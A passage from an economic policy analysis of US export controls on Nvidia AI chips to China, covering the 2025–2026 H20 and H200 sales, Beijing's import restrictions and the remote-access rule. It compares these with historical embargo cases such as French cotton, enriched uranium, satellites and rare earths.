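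The evidence for the rise in research spending is weaker than for the rise in patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each restricted firm with a similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The Bureau also considered how easily China could buy a product elsewhere when deciding what to drop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers identified suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some of those firms may have won their customers because they innovated. The paper does not establish whether the patents led to better products or higher productivity, and the restricted firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

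Still, these firms were responding long before the AI boom, so it is harder to attribute every later response to it. Other evidence supports this. *Geoeconomic Pressure*, by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, used language models to analyse large collections of text, including companies' calls with investors. Firms hit by tariffs mostly changed their prices, while firms hit by export controls disproportionately invested in research. *Discussion*, Pflueger's (2026) commentary on that work, adds that sanctions mainly led firms to adjust their supply chains. Managers may exaggerate their actions to investors, but it is hard to see why that would create this particular difference.

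Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that the controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. American suppliers whose customers came under controls became less likely to start selling to other Chinese firms, probably because those firms might pass the goods on. Federal Reserve researchers cited by Bloomfield and Gordon also found that Chinese firms turned to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. A relaxation of the controls would therefore have to reassure American exporters as well as Chinese buyers.

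The evidence suggests that Beijing would have tried to build its own chip industry even without the controls, but that the controls helped it succeed faster by giving domestic chipmakers customers. How much faster is unclear, because none of these studies measures the AI chip industry directly and nobody can observe what would have happened if China had kept buying freely after 2022.

### Telling protection from fear of coercion

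Whether Beijing lets its firms return to Nvidia depends on what it wants its restrictions to achieve. If it only wants to protect Huawei's current sales, it would probably admit Nvidia's chips while Huawei is sold out, because those imports take no orders away, and restrict them again once Huawei has chips to spare. If it fears coercion, it would probably refuse them even during a shortage, accepting less computing power to avoid becoming dependent on them.

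This test is not decisive. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the foreign input is dangerous because it takes users away from the home alternative. Imports can't do that directly as long as every Chinese chip has a buyer. But engineers with Nvidia chips may write for CUDA instead of CANN, and investors may hesitate to pay for new Chinese plants if they expect imports to continue. A government that fears coercion would worry about both, but so would a protectionist who cared about Huawei's sales in 2029. An article in Lawfare describes Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases as protectionist, an attempt to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

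So refusing imports during a shortage would rule out only short-sighted protection. Other choices would separate a patient protectionist from a government that fears coercion:

| Event | If Beijing is protecting its producers | If Beijing fears coercion |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign maker outside American control offers good chips | Restricts them too | Welcomes them |
| Washington makes a supply promise that would be costly to break | Changes little | Admits more imports |
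| Nvidia cuts its prices sharply | Tightens restrictions | Changes little |
| Nvidia adds a way to disable its chips remotely | Changes little | Refuses them |

The event in the first row is unlikely to happen soon, since almost every advanced chip depends on some American technology. A supply promise is the most useful test for an American government because it can make one itself. If Beijing is protecting its producers, better terms from Washington will achieve little until those producers can compete. If Beijing fears coercion, a limit on American demands could bring some customers back, and Washington might well accept such a limit.

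Beijing's treatment of rented chips is another clue to whether it fears a cut-off or wants to protect its own chipmakers. Purchased chips keep working after a cut-off, so a government that feared one should prefer its firms to buy rather than rent, and might even encourage them to stockpile, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Such a government would have little reason to block purchases while letting its firms rent the same chips abroad. That choice would make more sense for a protectionist government if the rented computing served customers whom Chinese chips could not yet supply, or if officials found renting harder to stop.

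Beijing may well have both motives, and different ministries may weigh them differently. A quota would serve both motives better than a complete ban. For example, officials could let a firm import one Nvidia chip for every Chinese chip it bought. This would guarantee Huawei's orders, keep engineers working with CANN, and still relieve some of the shortage. It would also limit how much leverage Washington could recover, because every firm that returned would keep a working alternative.

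## Checking against the H20 and H200 sales of 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the American government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, approved the much better H200, and then restricted the rental of Nvidia chips abroad. These changes are the closest thing we have to an experiment on whether lost customers come back. But Beijing was changing its own rules at the same time, so to interpret the sales figures we have to separate what Chinese firms wanted to buy from what their government allowed.

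### The sequence

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's weakened H20 chip in April 2025 and approved them again in August. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and probably told firms not to buy it, so an American licence no longer guaranteed a sale.

In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose peak speed is nearly seven times the H20's. The US Treasury would take 25% of every sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the US government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

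The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the terms into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would judge each application separately instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and it could send China at most half as many units of a product as American customers had received. The relaxation covered only chips going to China itself, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

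By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip.

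ByteDance and Tencent took the first substantial deliveries, about 10,000 chips each, in the weeks before 19 August. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 or so were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. (Jensen Huang had resigned the week before and returned as chief executive on 23 November.)

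Kress also said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. If nearly all of them were H200s and Nvidia charged $25,000 to $40,000 each, it sold between 60,000 and 96,000 chips. Counting them would lower the estimated Chinese-made share of China's computing at the end of 2026 by only about one percentage point. The $2.4 billion is also far too little to have paid for most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would come to only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of that stock. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

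The quantities shrink at each step from Washington's permission to a Chinese data centre:

| Step | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American licences, if all ten firms had the highest reported allowance | up to 1,000,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve in July | under 200,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales from late July to late October | roughly 60,000 to 96,000 |

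### What Chinese firms wanted

Orders for another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, give some idea of demand. This graphics card is weak enough to comply with American export limits. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of them. They wanted the most powerful Nvidia product they could legally get, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*. 杨 (2026) reports in *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* that all Chinese customers together ordered more than 6 million cards. That is twice the most that Nvidia expects to make for the whole world in 2027.

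But orders placed during a shortage exaggerate demand. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A firm that wants 100,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of whatever it orders has a good reason to order a million. Even if every Chinese customer did this, and real demand was only 5% to 10% of the orders, they would still want 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion at the list price of about $11,400. The lower figure is still more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter of the year.

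Prices are harder to inflate than orders. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington still banned the chip then, so its price tripled after the ban ended. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices for AI hardware everywhere, but the price of a two-year-old chip probably would not have tripled if Chinese firms had lost interest in it. The increase also suggests that the 25% tariff was not what kept sales low, because some buyers were apparently willing to pay far more than 25% above the old price.

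Prices for smuggled chips suggest that buyers would have preferred something newer. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, which Washington doesn't license for China. If such a server held eight B200s, the price was about 1 million yuan per H100-equivalent of computing, about a third more than the 750,000 yuan for the H200. Part of the difference may be payment for the smuggler's greater risk.

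The best evidence of demand comes from rentals, because firms don't need import permission to rent chips abroad. Chinese firms were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad and were still rushing to rent more in early November. So the same companies that had imported about 10,000 H200s each were using Nvidia chips on a much larger scale abroad, where Beijing's import approvals did not apply. The comparison is imperfect because some rented chips were newer than the H200 and some served customers outside China.

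### What Beijing allowed

Every H200 purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, according to a report in The Information relayed by AsiaOne. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first.

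Beijing's restrictions on the H200 bear on whether it fears American coercion or wants to protect its own chipmakers. A government that mainly feared coercion would be most reluctant to admit foreign chips for frontier training, but Beijing let in some H200s for training and reserved inference for domestic suppliers. That looks like protection, though a government protecting only its chipmakers' current sales would have let in far more chips while Huawei was sold out. A limit of under 200,000 chips fits a government that wants to relieve the worst of the shortage without letting its firms come to rely on imports, and it could want that for either reason.

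Regulators also wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips off the mainland, and directed them towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware notes that Hong Kong can't supply enough power for them. The H200 uses about as much electricity as the H100, so 600,000 of them would need roughly 750 megawatts before cooling. Perhaps officials wanted to store the chips nearby in case the shortage became worse. Stored chips add nothing to China's computing power and give engineers no reason to write for CUDA.

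### Lock-in, sunk costs or a government decision

The low uptake was mostly the result of a government decision. Firms in China ordered more from Nvidia than it could make, and some paid a large premium. If developers had been locked into Huawei's CANN software, they would have ignored the H200, and its price in China would have fallen once Washington licensed it. Few firms would have ordered Nvidia products without a large discount if the cost of switching back had been keeping them away.

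The timing supports this. Exports were minimal in mid-July, and then Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter. The important change was that Beijing began to let some chips in. The chip was the same, and the American rules had been in force since January. Nvidia had a large stock ready, so production wasn't the obstacle. Washington did cause part of the earlier delay, however, by taking until about May to clear the first ten buyers.

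But this evidence is a limited test of the theory of sunk costs, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent never stopped using Nvidia chips. They owned older ones, rented newer ones abroad and kept engineers who knew CUDA, so buying H200s required almost no switching. The theory predicts that such firms will keep buying even when Nvidia's advantage is small. A better test would be a firm that has moved all its work to Ascend, dismissed or retrained its CUDA engineers, and must pay to return. There may be hardly any large firms like that yet.

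The shortage also limits what we can learn about lock-in from the orders. A company that preferred Ascend but faced a wait of more than a year might buy H200s in the meantime. Its order would show that it can still use Nvidia's chips, which is enough to reject the claim that Chinese users would not return at any realistic price. We still would not know whether the company would keep buying from Nvidia once Huawei had chips to spare.

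### The test in the other direction

The American rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access is a cleaner test of leverage than the H200 sales, because it tightens a control instead of relaxing one. Relaxing a control tests leverage only if the other government lets the goods in. Beijing can't block a tighter control in the same way, because it can't order a foreign data centre to keep serving Chinese customers.

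Renting had been lawful because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not consider supplying computing power over a network to be an export. It reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore remotely use a chip in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to China.

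The new rule keeps part of that interpretation but requires a licence for chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that work as one share a single limit. To keep renting a million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese firms would have to spread them over about 1,300 separate data centres, which might work for inference but would be useless for training a large model.

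The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run are also exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or licence requirements of their own.

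Several transition dates matter:

- 19 December 2026: the grace period ends for certain shipments that were already on their way.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close, after which officials may revise the rule.
- 17 February 2027: data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit must have a licence, or "face future export restrictions".

The deadline was not until February, so the reactions in November were mostly to an expected loss. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the reduced access "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data-centre expansion. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho of Maybank said that at least two companies that build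 servers around Nvidia's chips had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

The bankers and server makers were responding to American law, so their caution shows that Washington can still cut off the supply, but not that Chinese firms needed the chips. The evidence of need comes from Tencent and Alibaba. If they could have replaced each rented Nvidia chip with an Ascend at the same cost, the rule would have given them no reason to delay a model or build less. Leverage requires both the ability to cut off supply and a customer whom the loss would hurt, and the United States still had both in November 2026.

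The harm will probably last more than a few months, since Wu was talking about a long-term target and even Alibaba, which designs its own AI chips, seems to expect to build less. Some of the harm could still be temporary, because losing a supplier at short notice disrupts a company even when it has a good alternative. Companies may also exaggerate the harm, since an American rule is a convenient excuse for a late model.

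Chinese commentary was calmer about the near future. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who thinks the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. A state newspaper has reason to play down the damage, but Chen also says the greater difficulty will come when companies need bigger clusters to train their next flagship models, a worry much like Lau's. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to be hurt most, because they own little hardware and would have to rent it from their larger rivals.

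All this is evidence that Washington can slow a rival, but it is less clear whether it can use that power to bargain. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that the government announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. A licence requirement gives Washington something to offer, because it can grant the licences. But by late November China's Commerce Ministry had only objected to the rule, and there was no sign of a concession. Washington was also under pressure. Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to its Entity List, as the administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

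### What the sales could not test

Nobody offered Chinese firms Nvidia's best chips. The H200 was two generations old when the first ones arrived, counting the chips Nvidia was preparing to ship elsewhere, and Chinese firms could rent better chips abroad until November. Allowing sales of current chips would help Chinese firms much more, but it might also give Beijing more reason to worry. We can learn little from the 2026 sales about which effect would be stronger.

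The terms also kept changing, which would have discouraged buyers even if Beijing had not intervened. Sales of licensed chips stopped twice in about nineteen months, with the H20 in April 2025 and the H200 in November 2026. A firm relying on this record alone would put the chance of at least one halt in any year at roughly 70%. The cloud firm in the earlier example needed a gain of $10 million a year to return if access was secure, but at this risk it would need about $150 million. Two events are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Chinese observers seem to reason this way. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses".

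The American government also looked divided over its export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A Chinese buyer holding a licence from the Bureau could reasonably wonder how far to rely on it. Nvidia may become more cautious too, since its board set up a committee in November to oversee compliance with export controls. If Washington relaxed its rules again in 2027, Nvidia's hesitation could keep sales low.

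Finally, the H200 sales were too brief to show whether a reopened market pulls developers back to CUDA. About three months passed between the first substantial deliveries and Nvidia's halt, whereas DeepSeek's move to Ascend took a year and a half. Having 10,000 extra Nvidia chips for three months would hardly change what code a company's engineers write or which skills it hires for. Answering the question would require cases in which a supplier returned and stayed for years.

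## Checking against earlier embargoes and supplier monopolies

Older cases can show whether a supplier that returns to a market regains its influence, because enough years have passed to see who kept buying from whom. Five useful cases are British cotton yarn in Napoleonic France, American enriched uranium, American commercial satellites, Chinese rare earths, and Russian processors made in foreign factories. They differ in who imposed the restriction. The French government shut out British yarn, much as Beijing now shuts out most H200s, whereas American officials turned away their own uranium customers.

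### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin many threads at once, and France had 900. The French knew roughly how the machines worked, and both the state and private mill owners hired British engineers to build them. But Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London, and few French mills could survive competition from imports.

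War disrupted trade with Britain from 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon tried to close the whole continent to British goods. French cotton spinning then grew quickly, but it might have grown anyway. To isolate the effect of protection, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) compares regions within the French Empire. The blockade was much less effective in the south, where smugglers brought yarn in through Spain and the Mediterranean. Yarn bound for the north took long detours through Heligoland or Gothenburg and then travelled overland. Northern mills therefore received much more protection than southern ones, for reasons unrelated to how promising they were.

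In a 2015 draft of the study, Juhász reconstructed the smuggling routes from ship movements reported in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. A kilometre at sea counted as 0.15 kilometres on land, because sea transport was cheaper. On this measure the average region's distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The effect on spinning comes from the equation

S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ ln D_it + ε_it

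where S_it is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants in region i in year t, and D_it is the region's distance from London. The term α_i captures whatever was permanently different about a region, δ_t captures changes that affected every region alike, and ε_it is whatever remains. The estimate of γ is about 33, so a region whose distance doubled gained about 23 more spindles per thousand inhabitants than a region whose distance stayed the same. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, showed no such pattern. Across the empire, capacity rose from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, while some southern mills went bankrupt.

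The protected regions kept their lead after peace reopened the old trade routes. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The total number of spindles in France grew from about 1 million to 3 million and then almost 5 million over the same period, so the protected regions roughly kept the share they had gained for 75 years. Old equipment can't explain this, since a spinning jenny lasted only about ten years. Mills in regions with more spinning in 1812 also produced more per worker in 1840, which suggests that mills learned from their neighbours. The wider benefit faded sooner, with industrial output per person higher in these regions in 1860 but no longer detectably so in 1896.

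These results show that northern France outgrew southern France. They don't show that French mills could have survived free trade with Britain, because France put up tariffs and other barriers after 1815. Exports are better evidence of whether the mills could compete. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and cotton made up 7.5% of its exports in 1828. The long-run multipliers are also less certain than they look, because the statistical link between the blockade and spinning capacity in 1812 is weaker than economists usually want for this method.

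Juhász has warned against using the study to argue for protection today, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, and the argument applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. China is behind in AI chips, and American controls are partly meant to stop technology and people from moving there, so its position is unusually close to that of France in 1806. Britain had already banned the export of machines, but France did not build a large industry until the cheap yarn stopped coming.

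### American uranium enrichment

The uranium case is the closest parallel to attaching safety conditions to chips. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 or 4%. Enrichment raises that share, and much further enrichment produces material for bombs. From the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, three US government plants did most of the enrichment for reactors outside the communist countries. The US government supplied the fuel only if customers agreed to use it peacefully and accept inspections, conditions known as safeguards.

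Cheap supply held back rivals at first. In the late 1950s France tried to persuade its neighbours to build a joint enrichment plant, but an American offer of cheap and ample uranium discouraged them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*. France went ahead alone and had a plant running by 1967, mainly for its hydrogen bomb. No country without nuclear weapons had an enrichment plant until the early 1970s.

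The United States then gave its customers several reasons to look for other suppliers, which GAO, Congress's auditor, described in *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980). Under the original contracts, the United States promised to meet all of a reactor's needs for up to 30 years, and the customer could order more fuel at 180 days' notice. For nine months from late 1972, the government offered no long-term contracts. The new contract introduced in 1973 required customers to sign eight years before the first delivery, pay part of the price in advance, and commit to fixed quantities for ten years whether or not they turned out to need them.

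Utilities feared a shortage and rushed to sign contracts. By the end of June 1974, they had requested fuel for 257,000 megawatts of reactors, on top of the 107,000 already under contract. The government stopped taking orders in August and didn't return to the market until July 1978.

In *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, Montange (1986) blames the closure for forcing foreign governments to build competing plants. Montange adds that officials took these measures largely to make room for private American companies, which they wanted to build the next plants. No private American supplier appeared, and European companies entered the market instead.

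The dates fit this account only partly. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands announced a joint venture in 1968, and in 1970 they signed the treaty that created Urenco. France and its partners set up the other European supplier, Eurodif, in 1973. Both existed before the order book closed, although Eurodif decided to build its large plant only in 1974. The closure probably helped the European plants win customers more than it caused them to be built.

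The United States lost its leverage as a supplier of enriched uranium well before it lost its customers. In 1979 it still had contracts for about 71% of the enriched uranium needed abroad, and the Energy Department expected to have 43% in 1990. But GAO had already concluded that relying on enrichment for leverage was "outdated and unrealistic". By the mid-1980s, foreign plants would be able to supply every foreign customer then under US contract, so a threat to cut one off would soon have little effect. Customers had also begun to insist on a clause that let them cancel without charge if Congress added new conditions to exports.

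The *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a US government document from the 1970s, warned that any lost business "would be difficult to regain even with a more aggressive market stance later". Congress tried to regain it in 1978 by promising a reliable nuclear supply to countries with good non-proliferation policies. GAO later found that these assurances either gave other countries little incentive or had not materialised.

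By 1985 price had become an obstacle too. *Statement of David L. Bodde* (Bodde, 1985), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office, compared suppliers' prices per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. The United States charged $135, Eurodif about $115 and Urenco about $90. Urenco's centrifuges used far less energy than the older American process. The four main suppliers could together produce 42 million SWU a year, more than twice what the world had used in 1983. Bodde judged that many buyers had committed to foreign suppliers and were unlikely to choose American enrichment "at any price". About a fifth of the demand expected in the 1990s, from countries such as Japan, Korea and Sweden, was still open to a better offer.

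Bodde thought the United States could still win back some of the market. In one scenario, with new technology and prices that did not try to recover past investment, the American share of the world market would have risen from 47% to between 55% and 60% by the late 1990s. But much of that would have been sales to American utilities, which give Washington no leverage abroad. The privatised company that took over the plants failed with both of the new technologies, centrifuges and lasers, and went bankrupt, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*. Its last large plant closed in 2013. Russia's state nuclear company came to control about 40% of the world market, with American utilities among its customers. GAO reported in 2026 that the United States, once the monopoly supplier, has no fully domestic enrichment capability.

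### What became of the safeguards

The safeguards survived the loss of the monopoly, but they needed a new basis. In the mid-1970s exporters began to compete by placing fewer conditions on buyers. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil almost everything needed to make nuclear fuel, including an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Washington failed to get the sellers to cancel, so it pressed the buyers. South Korea gave way because it relied on the United States for its defence, while Pakistan and Brazil refused.

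Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, started meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions. The group had grown to fifteen by 1976, when it agreed on export guidelines. These were not legally binding, but they meant that a buyer could no longer escape safeguards by changing supplier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave most countries a separate legal duty to accept inspections.

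Congress had less success acting alone. In 1978 it required stricter conditions in existing agreements as well as new ones, and some customers cited the law as a reason to buy elsewhere. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, argues that American policymakers have fewer tools to influence proliferation when the United States captures only a fragment of the nuclear export market. Safeguards outlasted the monopoly only because the new suppliers agreed to impose them too, which is a discouraging precedent for chips.

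### American satellites

In 1999 Congress placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons. Even one American component brought a foreign satellite under these rules, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, so foreign manufacturers had a strong reason to avoid American parts. Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* reports that the European company Thales Alenia Space developed an "ITAR-free" satellite for this purpose.

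By two estimates, American manufacturers lost between 35% and 40% of their earlier share of the world market. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* quotes a study that put their share at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review gives an average of 83% before the change and 50% after it, so the two estimates must be based on different measures.

How much of that loss the controls caused is disputed. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) attributes it partly to the worldwide spread of space technology and to decisions by governments in Europe, Japan, China and India to develop their own satellite industries. Both would have cut the American share under any export rules. The American share in the base years may also have been unusually high, because those years include the launch of Iridium and Globalstar, two large satellite networks built mainly by American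 companies. The Space Review itself says that the decline can't be blamed entirely on the rules.

The effect on Chinese customers is clearer. After the change, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules, and several chose European satellites instead. A general spread of technology would have reduced American sales everywhere, but it probably would not have ended them in the one large market where the rules were strictest.

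Congress allowed the controls to be loosened in a 2013 defence law, and most commercial communications satellites left the ITAR on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls* page. Three years later, de Selding answered "Yes, but" in *Has U.S. satellite export reform worked?*, because customers were still nervous about the old rules, even for products they no longer covered. The reform also kept the controls on China, so Chinese customers, who had left most completely, could not return.

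It is hard to estimate how many of the others did. Operators were starting to order fewer of the large satellites on which the earlier market shares depended. SpaceX later began building thousands of small ones for its own use, which raises the American share of production without winning back any foreign buyers.

### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are the best case for the view that relaxing restrictions can restore leverage. They are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors and missiles. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That July its government cut the export quota for the second half of the year by about 70%. In September, during a dispute with Japan over islands, shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months, though the Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. By mid-2011, prices for several rare earths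 had risen about tenfold.

Those prices attracted new producers. The American company Molycorp reopened and rebuilt a mine at Mountain Pass in California, and the Australian company Lynas developed a mine in Western Australia and a processing plant in Malaysia. Manufacturers also found ways to use less of the rare earths, and smugglers took large quantities out of China. Prices collapsed before either company's new plants were running properly. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014 and abolished its export quotas at the start of 2015. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy that June.

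Lynas faced the same low prices, but its lenders eased their terms when it struggled to pay. A Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz had agreed in 2011 to provide $250 million in return for a secure supply to Japan. The share of Japan's rare earths bought from China fell from about 90% to about 60%.

China lost some of its mining share but kept about 90% of refining, including almost all refining of the heavier rare earths that let magnets withstand heat. When new owners restarted Mountain Pass, they sent its output to China for processing. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and within weeks some foreign car factories had to stop production. This pressure led to Washington's concession on chip-design software that July.

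So China used its leverage, provoked its customers into building alternatives, and had the leverage back within fifteen years. Relaxing the quotas explains only part of this recovery. Most of the fall in prices happened while the quotas were still in force, so abolishing them finished off a rival that was already failing. China also did not have to win customers back the way Nvidia would. A magnet maker can use neodymium from any mine if it is pure enough, so buyers returned as soon as the Chinese product was cheaper.

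It probably mattered most that the American government let Molycorp fail. Washington didn't keep out Chinese metal, guarantee a price or lend money on the scale Japan did. Its policy has since changed. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that now owns Mountain Pass and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years. If Beijing relaxes its controls again and prices fall, that mine should survive.

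### Russian processors and the Soviet precedent

Before 2022, Russia had two well-known families of domestically designed processors, Elbrus and Baikal. TSMC made the modern versions in Taiwan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, Taiwan and others restricted chip exports, and TSMC stopped making the Russian processors.

Russia had no comparable manufacturer of its own. Its most advanced large chipmaker, Mikron, worked at about 90 nanometres, whereas the Russian designs used 28 or 16. For these older processes, the number still roughly reflects circuit size, so a 28-nanometre design would take up about ten times the area at 90 nanometres and run more slowly. Russian buyers turned to Chinese chips and Western ones that traders re-exported through places such as Hong Kong and Turkey.

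Russia has not regained access, so this case can't show whether Russian customers would come back. It does show that a good chip design is of little use without a factory to make it. Russia had designers, programmers and a government eager for independence, but it still depended on other countries for its better processors because it couldn't manufacture them itself. Huawei also lost access to TSMC, in 2020, but it could turn to SMIC.

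Russia's weakness in chips goes back to the Soviet period, when the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports of advanced technology through a body called CoCom (1949–1994). *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that it is difficult to say whether CoCom worked. An American defence official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still obtained much restricted technology. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold it milling equipment, and American analysts later found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers.

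According to the study, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at spreading technology and turning it into products, and less because it couldn't get the technology from the West. Chinese companies are much better at both. An embargo that delayed Soviet planners by two to five years might therefore delay Huawei and SMIC by less, although today's chipmaking machines are much harder to copy or run without the supplier's help than those of 1978. CoCom's history doesn't show whether customers return after an embargo, because the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time CoCom closed.

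CoCom's controls kept expanding. In 1976 an influential report for the Pentagon argued for controlling the knowledge needed to make products instead of the products. Civilian and military factories use the same knowledge, so the lists grew. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that broader lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. An ally that defects can supply what the controls withhold, so a supplier can lose its leverage even if the target never makes the restricted product itself.

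### What separated recovery from loss

| Case | Restriction | What customers turned to | After access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton | France shut out British yarn, 1806–13 | Mechanised mills, mostly in the north | The mills kept growing behind tariffs |
| Enriched uranium | United States refused new orders, 1974–78 | Urenco, Eurodif and Soviet supply | The United States lost its leverage and later its plants |
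| Satellites | United States applied weapons rules, 1999–2014 | European satellites without American parts | Some recovery, hard to measure; none in China |
| Rare earths | China limited exports, 2010–15 | Mines in California and Australia | One producer failed, one survived; China had strong leverage in 2025 |
| Russian processors | United States, Taiwan and others, since 2022 | Chinese and re-exported Western chips | Access has not returned |

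The new producers survived where somebody was willing to pay for them after the emergency. France protected its producers with tariffs, and Japan kept lending to Lynas. Eurodif's member countries had each agreed to buy a fixed share of its output, and some ended up with more enriched uranium than they needed. Molycorp depended on high prices and failed when they fell. Beijing has funded its chip industry since 2014, well before it faced an emergency, so a few years of cheap Nvidia chips are unlikely to bankrupt Huawei.

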